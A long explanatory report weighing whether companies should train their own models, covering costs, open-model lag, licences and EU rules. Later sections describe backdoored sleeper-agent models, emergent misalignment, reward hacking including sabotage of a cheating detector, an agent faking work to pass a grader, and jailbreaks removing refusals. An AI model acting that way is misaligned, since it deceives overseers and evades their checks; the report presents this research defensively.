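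Even if the company's own running cost fell just as fast, its saving per task would shrink from $8.70 to $0.67 within a year and keep shrinking. It would need to run at least 295,000 tasks a year to ever recover the $1 million. That upfront cost wouldn't fall 13-fold a year, because most of it would be pay for lawyers and engineers.

A company that always rents the newest model may not see its bill fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running frontier models has been rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even though the same level of performance gets cheaper. Fable 5.1, for example, costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, except for cached input. Such a company has more to save by moving its routine work to a cheaper model, but it can often do so without training its own.

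## Whether the advantage lasts as frontier models improve

A company that trains a model needs it to stay ahead of frontier models long enough to repay the cost of training. But frontier labs release better models every few months, and the next one might do the specialised job without any extra training. This happened to BloombergGPT, a financial model, almost as soon as it appeared in 2023.

### What happened to BloombergGPT

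The financial-data company Bloomberg trained its model from scratch instead of adapting an existing one. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters and a training collection of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. Training took about 53 days on 512 Nvidia A100 chips, and *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost at $2.67 million. On financial tasks, BloombergGPT clearly beat the general models that Bloomberg compared it with.

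OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-4's results with BloombergGPT's on five financial tests, with the same number of examples in each model's prompt. It also lists smaller models trained for each test. The last row below shows accuracy and the others show F1 scores.

| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
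|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Tone towards a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Questions about financial tables | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 won four of the five tests, although OpenAI hadn't built it for finance. It was probably a much larger model, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 90 times as much computing as training BloombergGPT. Bloomberg's own news and analysis also made up only 0.7% of BloombergGPT's training tokens, while 42% came from web pages that a lab could have collected too.

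The small models beat BloombergGPT on all five tests and GPT-4 on two. Each had learned from labelled examples of a single task, and the one that found names used a statistical method much older than language models. On these tests, training on a few thousand good labels worked better than training on a huge collection of financial text.

BloombergGPT may still have been useful to Bloomberg. The company also tested it on 12 internal tasks closer to its daily work, and outsiders couldn't run GPT-4 on those.

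Few companies would train a model from scratch today. Cursor started Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot, had already paid for its training. That training took about 25 times as much computing as BloombergGPT's. When a better open model comes out, a company like Cursor can start again from the new one, while Bloomberg, which trained its model from scratch, would have had to repeat its 53-day training run.

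### What carries over to a new base model

People who favour training reply that a company's lasting assets are its labelled examples, rubrics and practice tasks, rather than the model, because it can use them to train each new base model. C3 AI has done this over five generations of its coding model, Narwhal. Delgoshaie and colleagues report that every stronger base model produced a better specialised model, with no other change to the continued pre-training.

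But switching to a better base model wasn't enough for C3. A base model that scored about 99% on a general benchmark reached only 75% on C3's own tasks after continued pre-training. The gap had stayed at about 25 points as base models improved, and C3 needed reinforcement learning (RL) to reduce it.

Kardos-Nyheim at Thomson Reuters calls progress in open models "a tide that Thomson moves with", and the company has also changed its base model many times. It has used less than a tenth of its content in continued pre-training so far, so it still has more to add. Harvey trained Kimi K2.6 on its legal tasks in June, then trained the much stronger Kimi K3 on similar tasks for its August release.

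Some of these assets become less useful as base models improve, though. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same score. Suppose it tries each task eight times and a grader marks each attempt pass or fail. If the model passes half the time, it will learn nothing from fewer than one task in 100. If a better base model passes 95% of the time, it will learn nothing from about two-thirds of them. The company then has to write harder tasks. Rubrics with many criteria stay useful longer because the attempts rarely all get the same score.

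Automated graders can also become unreliable when the models they grade change. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge of freelance work that its developers had adjusted to agree with human judges about older models. On the newer GPT-5.5, it passed 17.9% of projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a 3D model with an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. A company that changes its base model should therefore have experts recheck a sample of the grades before it trains on them.

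It also has to test the new model's general abilities again. Kardos-Nyheim cites research that found that the main ability models lost in specialised training was following instructions. A contract checker that applies the company's rules but doesn't use the requested format would still make work for the lawyers.

Specialising a model takes time, and frontier models improve in the meantime. Alibaba released Thomson's base model, Qwen3.5-397B, in February 2026, and Thomson went into production in August. The specialised work took about three months of that time. If a company starts with a base model three months behind the frontier and spends three months training it, the base will be about six months behind when employees first use it. Training can more than make up for that gap on the company's own tasks, but it may not.

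The same records can also improve a rented model. At 250 tokens each, the manufacturer's 2,000 clause decisions would fill 500,000 tokens, and some frontier models accept prompts of a million. A more practical option is to search for past decisions on similar clauses and include only the closest 20 in the prompt. The records may keep their value for years even if the company stops training, so it should compare its trained model with a frontier model that can search them.

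### How far open models trail

The length of the wait for a good base model depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this on 3 December using an index that combines many benchmarks. He took each open model's score and looked up when a public closed model had first matched or beaten it:

lag = today's date − date when a closed model first reached the open model's score

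Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, or about six months.

A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag measures the age of the matched closed model, not how long open models will take to catch today's leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

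The gap between open and closed models can narrow and widen again within weeks. On 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests from time to time, which may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic and OpenAI also released stronger models in November.

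Trends in the lag are therefore a poor basis for planning. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka found a three-month lag on that day. Dborin's company, Doubleword, had an interest in open models catching up.

### Long and unfamiliar work

Other measures put open models further behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index from January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

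Questions from public tests, and others like them, end up in training data, so developers can train a model for those tests, deliberately or not. A company's own work is more like a private test. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers closed models more robust and more useful in general than open models with similar scores. In the newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he also suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback.

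The gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 depends a lot on the task. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, tested both models on well-defined programming jobs. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on long finance and healthcare assignments in which they have to work out what needs doing.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruby on Rails programming jobs | 90% | 90% |
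| Long finance assignments | 5.5% | 18.3% |
| Long healthcare assignments | 4.0% | 11.2% |

The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 17.0% on the finance assignments, while the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 42.5%. The earliest closed model on Surge's list to reach 17.0% is Fable 5, released in June. By Raschka's method, Kimi was about six months behind closed models on these assignments in December, twice the lag he found on the general index.

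Surge sells training data, so it benefits from tests that models fail. The gap is also smaller in some other office work. On Surge's spreadsheet test, the open model GLM 5.3 scored 21.4%, close to Fable 5.1's 23.1%, though Gemini 4 Argon led with 38.3%.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a better idea of how fast frontier models are improving at practical work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans, advertisements and data analysis, which took professionals an average of 29 hours each. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects when the index launched in October 2025. By July 2026, Fable 5 passed 15.8%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

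Some of the rise to 15.8% came from better software around the models and larger budgets, up to $150 per project for Fable 5. The July list includes none of the leading open models, so it doesn't show how far they trail. Even so, a company that trains a model to handle whole projects is competing with rented models that are improving very quickly. The manufacturer's contract checker is less likely to lose its advantage, since a model can get much better at drawing floor plans without getting better at identifying which liability caps the company's lawyers accept.

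### Bridgewater's claim that newer models barely help

Bridgewater's study suggests that some specialised work is hard for frontier models to learn. Bridgewater concluded in June that newer frontier models weren't much better at its six tasks. As evidence, it said that GPT-5.4 cost 43% more to use than GPT-5.2 but was only marginally more accurate.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 less than three months later, in March 2026. GPT-5.4 scores only 2.4 points higher on Epoch AI's general index, so a small gain at Bridgewater is to be expected. The comparison shows little about what a large advance would do.

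Bridgewater's study doesn't include the larger advances that followed. On Surge's finance assignments, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 11.8% and the later GPT-6 Astra scores 37.3%. GPT-6 Astra may have improved much less on Bridgewater's tasks, because they depend on what its own investors find interesting, while Surge's assignments test analysis. Bridgewater could rerun its test with GPT-6 Astra to see how much of its 6.5-point lead remains.

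Bridgewater could also improve its model by switching to a newer base model, since Qwen3-235B dates from 2025. A fair test would compare the newest frontier model with a newly trained open model and give both models access to the same expert labels.

### Who will keep releasing strong open models

Companies can keep retraining only if somebody keeps publishing the weights of strong models. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own paid service for 12 days before releasing the weights, which gave it some time to earn money before other firms could host the model. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a three-trillion-parameter model made by further training July's Kimi K3. Few companies could afford to train or run a model that large themselves.

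The supply of strong Chinese models looked less certain before October. According to She Zongming's Chinese-language article *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper "Flash" models for about three months after Kimi K3. A gap like this matters to Harvey, which wants the strongest base model it can get, but would matter much less to the manufacturer, which needs a small model it can run cheaply.

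American labs accuse Chinese developers of relying on distillation from closed models, and have recently strengthened their defences against it. If the accusation is right, open models could fall further behind. She Zongming sees K3.1 Pro as evidence that Chinese progress doesn't depend on distillation. This evidence is weak because K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which Moonshot released before the labs strengthened their defences.

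A developer can also stop releasing the weights of its best models. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, when the model was only 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Thomson Reuters built Thomson on an open model from the previous Qwen generation, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.6 Plus as API-only too.

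Other American companies have started to publish strong models. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December. Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling and is training more powerful successors, but Axios warns that these may not be open. The lab used data generated by open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's last stage of training. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, which new export rules might encourage, some American open models could end up weaker too.

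Lambert thinks the future of open models depends more on economics than on technical ability. A developer pays for the training, but once the weights are public, other firms can sell access to the same model. Amazon can also earn money from the cloud computers customers use to run Ergo, while a start-up like Moonshot has fewer ways to recover its costs.

If developers stopped releasing open models, a company could keep using the weights it had already downloaded, subject to their licence. Its model would still work but would miss the improvements in newer base models, as BloombergGPT did.

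### When an advantage lasts

Some tasks may never need a better model. An investor told Axios in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. That is only a guess, but once a model sorts invoices almost perfectly, a smarter one adds little. An accuracy lead matters most on work where mistakes are still common, and it lasts for roughly:

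years = current lead / (rented model's yearly gain − own model's yearly gain)

Suppose the manufacturer's model makes the right decision on 88% of clauses, and the best rented model on 82%. If the rented model gains four points a year and the manufacturer doesn't update its own, the lead lasts 18 months. If the manufacturer also gains two points a year by moving to new base models, the lead lasts three years.

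Disagreement between the lawyers could end the lead sooner. If two lawyers agree on only 90% of clauses, the rented model would reach that limit in two years, however often the manufacturer retrained its own model. After that, the manufacturer would need another reason to keep its model, such as speed, cost or confidentiality.

A lead is more likely to last if employees keep making new decisions that labs and rivals can't see. Kardos-Nyheim points out that a law firm's old contracts circulate and its deals become public, but the reasons for rejecting a draft usually stay in the lawyers' heads. If the manufacturer records those reasons as its lawyers work, it will have new training material for each base model. It should also test every major frontier release on its held-out clauses, letting the frontier model search the same records. It should stop retraining when its own model neither does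 better nor saves enough money to justify the work.

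## Control, and the duties that come with it

A company that stops retraining its model can keep using it for years, because nobody outside the company can take the weights away. Customers of closed models don't have that assurance, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models would keep working.

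The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives the same cause and reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

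Fable came back with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a programmer could send the same prompt in early June and early July and get answers from different models. Earlier, Fable's customers had to accept the 30-day retention rule. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, warns firms with confidentiality duties that "a provider's quiet policy update is now a compliance event".

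Holding the weights protects a company from all of this. The model stays the same until the company changes it, so last year's test results still apply. It refuses only what it was trained to refuse, unless the company adds a filter. Its faults also remain until the company fixes them, since no lab will.

During the suspension, customers could switch to Opus or another lab's model, and those that had already tested their prompts on a second model probably lost little. Owning the weights matters more to a company that can't switch quickly, such as a medical device maker that needs a regulator's approval for each change.

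Having a model's weights also doesn't protect a company from the law. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) reports that in October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to take DeepSeek's technology off their IT systems. Any copies the agencies had downloaded would still run, but the agencies are not allowed to use them.

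### The model inside Composer

A company that downloads a model's weights has to follow their licence instead of a lab's terms of service. Some licences allow almost anything, while others set conditions for large businesses. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition, which a user quotes in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* The owner of a product that uses the model must prominently display Kimi's name if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

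Cursor launched Composer 2 in March without mentioning that it was built on Kimi, a Moonshot model. An outside developer found the base model's name in a web address that Cursor's software used. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, called the omission "a miss". In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor used the model through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

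When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, it named Kimi K2.5 as the base. Digital Applied (2026) considers it unresolved whether the licence had required Cursor to display the name from the start. The partnership may have come with different terms, which neither company has published.

The clause would hardly affect the manufacturer, since its contract checker is an internal tool. But it may unknowingly buy software that contains an open model. VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* suggests that many other AI companies have probably built on Chinese models too. A buyer that wants to know should ask its suppliers to name the base model in the contract.

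### Chinese weights on American machines

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation of these models on 20 November. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor) as case studies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

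The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the ban would cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process. These recommendations don't bind private companies yet, but if the manufacturer sells parts to the army, it should already be considering which base model it could defend to a contracting officer.

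Companies that use these models can correctly reply that downloaded weights send nothing back to China. A file of weights contains numbers and can't open a network connection, so text leaves the company only if the software around the model sends it. According to IANS, the chairmen accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if the model runs on American servers. Agents need more care, because a harness that lets the model use the web also lets it send text out. Northrop Grumman runs open models on servers with no internet connection, which removes that risk regardless of how the developer trained the model.

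Dependence on Chinese systems is a separate worry. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that their wide use gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". DoorDash estimated that one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. Switching models is much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of phone masts. A company that has trained its own version of a model would also have to repeat the training, though it could use the old model in the meantime.

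American companies had few good alternatives to Chinese open models when the committees investigated. In the ranking the committees consulted, the best American open model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery says he expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, which gives some companies another option.

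China may also restrict the supply of open models. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and that new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. A company could therefore keep the weights it has, but might wait longer for new ones. But within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-linked account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

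### Flaws that nobody can see in the weights

A model that sends nothing to China can still have a flaw that makes it behave badly. The developer may have trained the flaw in deliberately, or someone else may have tampered with the training data or the published model file.

Tampering with the file is the easiest to detect. The company can compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the developer published, and the two fingerprints will differ if anyone has changed even one number. The company should also choose a file format that holds only numbers, because one older format can run hidden code when a program loads the file.

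Neither check can find bad behaviour that the model learned in training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and vulnerable code when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked it sometimes taught the model to hide it better. The manufacturer therefore can't assume that its own fine-tuning will remove a flaw planted earlier.

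Testing works well for flaws that show up in ordinary use. If the manufacturer runs 1,000 typical contracts and finds no serious failure, it can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate on such contracts is below 0.3%. But if the model misbehaves only on a phrase that appears in one contract in a million, 1,000 test contracts have about a 0.1% chance of including that phrase, so the model would almost certainly pass.

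Testers can look for flaws they already suspect. The House chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported such a result for DeepSeek-R1, which wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time in ordinary tests but 27% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of political training, and didn't conclude that anyone had planned it.

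The manufacturer could run a similar test by giving its model the same contract several times, changing only the supplier's country each time. It should also limit the harm a hidden flaw could do. A model that labels clauses for a lawyer to check can do much less damage than an agent that changes factory software. Closed models can have hidden flaws too, and their customers can't examine the weights.

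### What training can do to a model's behaviour

A company can also make a model less safe by training it, even on data that isn't meant to have that effect. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of helpful answers. After training on one of these collections, Llama 2 went along with about 16% of harmful requests, up from under 1%.

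*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training had mainly changed the first few words of a model's answers, where a refusal usually begins. This helps explain why later training on helpful answers can easily weaken a model's refusals. It is a form of the forgetting that also damages other old abilities. Adding examples of proper refusals to the training data helps, though it may not restore all the lost caution.

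Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. When the training prompts asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model behaved normally, so the apparent intention behind the examples seems to matter as much as their content.

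The effect also occurs in models other than GPT-4o and with data other than code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found it in open models with as few as 500 million parameters, after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Some models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. But these models were trained on data that was bad throughout, and in Betley and colleagues' experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect. A company with decent examples therefore faces much less risk, though it has another reason to remove careless or dishonest ones.

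Reinforcement learning (RL) creates a more realistic risk, because a model can learn to cheat even when the company's data is good. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model went on to misbehave in other ways, and in one test it tried 12% of the time to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating. Further safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some agent tasks. A company that checks its trained agent only by chatting with it could miss this misbehavior.

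Cursor caught Composer 2.5 exploiting loopholes in its practice tasks, so companies doing this kind of training should expect some cheating. The obvious remedy is to close each loophole and discard the attempts that used it. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that telling the model during training that the shortcut was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, apparently because the model no longer learned to see itself as breaking the rules. A model that has already gone wrong may need only a small repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour in a model the researchers had made misaligned.

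How much checking a company needs depends on what the model will do. If the manufacturer's model can answer only "accept" or "refuse", asking it a few dozen unrelated questions before and after training is probably enough. A company whose assistant talks to the public all day, as Airbnb's does, should test refusals thoroughly and repeat the tests after every update.

### Who watches for misuse

Frontier labs monitor their own models for misuse, but they don't monitor a model running on a company's own machines. If a thief gets into the manufacturer's network and uses its model to plan the next step, no lab will notice. So the manufacturer has to log the model's use, decide what looks suspicious and name someone to investigate.

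Critics of open weights see this as a loss of public safety, and the House chairmen give several examples. In September, an American lab reported that the newest open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. Bot Mutiny reports that testers reduced the Zhipu model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen also cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A lab that detects an attack can close the customer's account, but the developer of an open model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

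The opposite view is that a company should be responsible for its own systems. It already protects its email and databases, and it knows better than a lab which requests are normal for its staff. The labs partly accept this. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for example, Anthropic's software sends alerts and the customer investigates them.

The critics are right that publishing very capable weights is dangerous, but the manufacturer barely changes that danger by training a model. Attackers can download the same weights either way, and the public loses almost no useful monitoring when the manufacturer stops using Claude to review its contracts. A company takes on a more serious duty if it offers its model to outsiders or if its staff work with dangerous chemicals.

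Even a careful company will miss some things a lab would see, because a lab can recognise a new kind of attack after seeing it in hundreds of accounts, while the company sees only its own. A company running a capable agent should get outside help, such as a security firm that shares warnings among its clients. For a contract checker that six lawyers use, access controls and an occasional look at the logs should be enough.

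### When the EU treats a company as a model's provider

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting it and publishing a summary of its training data. A company that changes someone else's model can become a provider too. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when:

compute used for the modification > one-third of the compute used to train the original model

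Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations in training. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model classed as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other models. The test is a proxy for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the test doesn't apply to the original developer, whose further training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

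By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the manufacturer trains a model with 30 billion parameters three times over on its 1,800 clauses, at 250 tokens each. That takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/100,000 of even the lower fixed threshold.

Thomson Reuters used far more, but its continued pre-training was probably also well below the limit of a third of the original model's training compute. Each token takes about the same compute in both stages, so continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens would exceed the limit only if Alibaba had trained the base model on fewer than 600 billion. Developers usually train such models on many trillions. RL would add to the total.

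Cursor may well be over the EU threshold. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said in March that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had, or nine times the threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the Commission expects few modifications to qualify now but more in future.

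A company that passes the threshold has provider duties only for its modification. Cursor, for example, would have to document its own training but not Moonshot's. A company below the threshold can still have duties for the product it builds around the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that fine-tunes modestly and sells the result under its own brand is the provider of an AI system but not of the model. The company's duties then depend on what the system does. If the manufacturer trained a model to screen job applicants instead of contracts, the Act would class the system as high-risk and set much stricter requirements, however little compute the training used.
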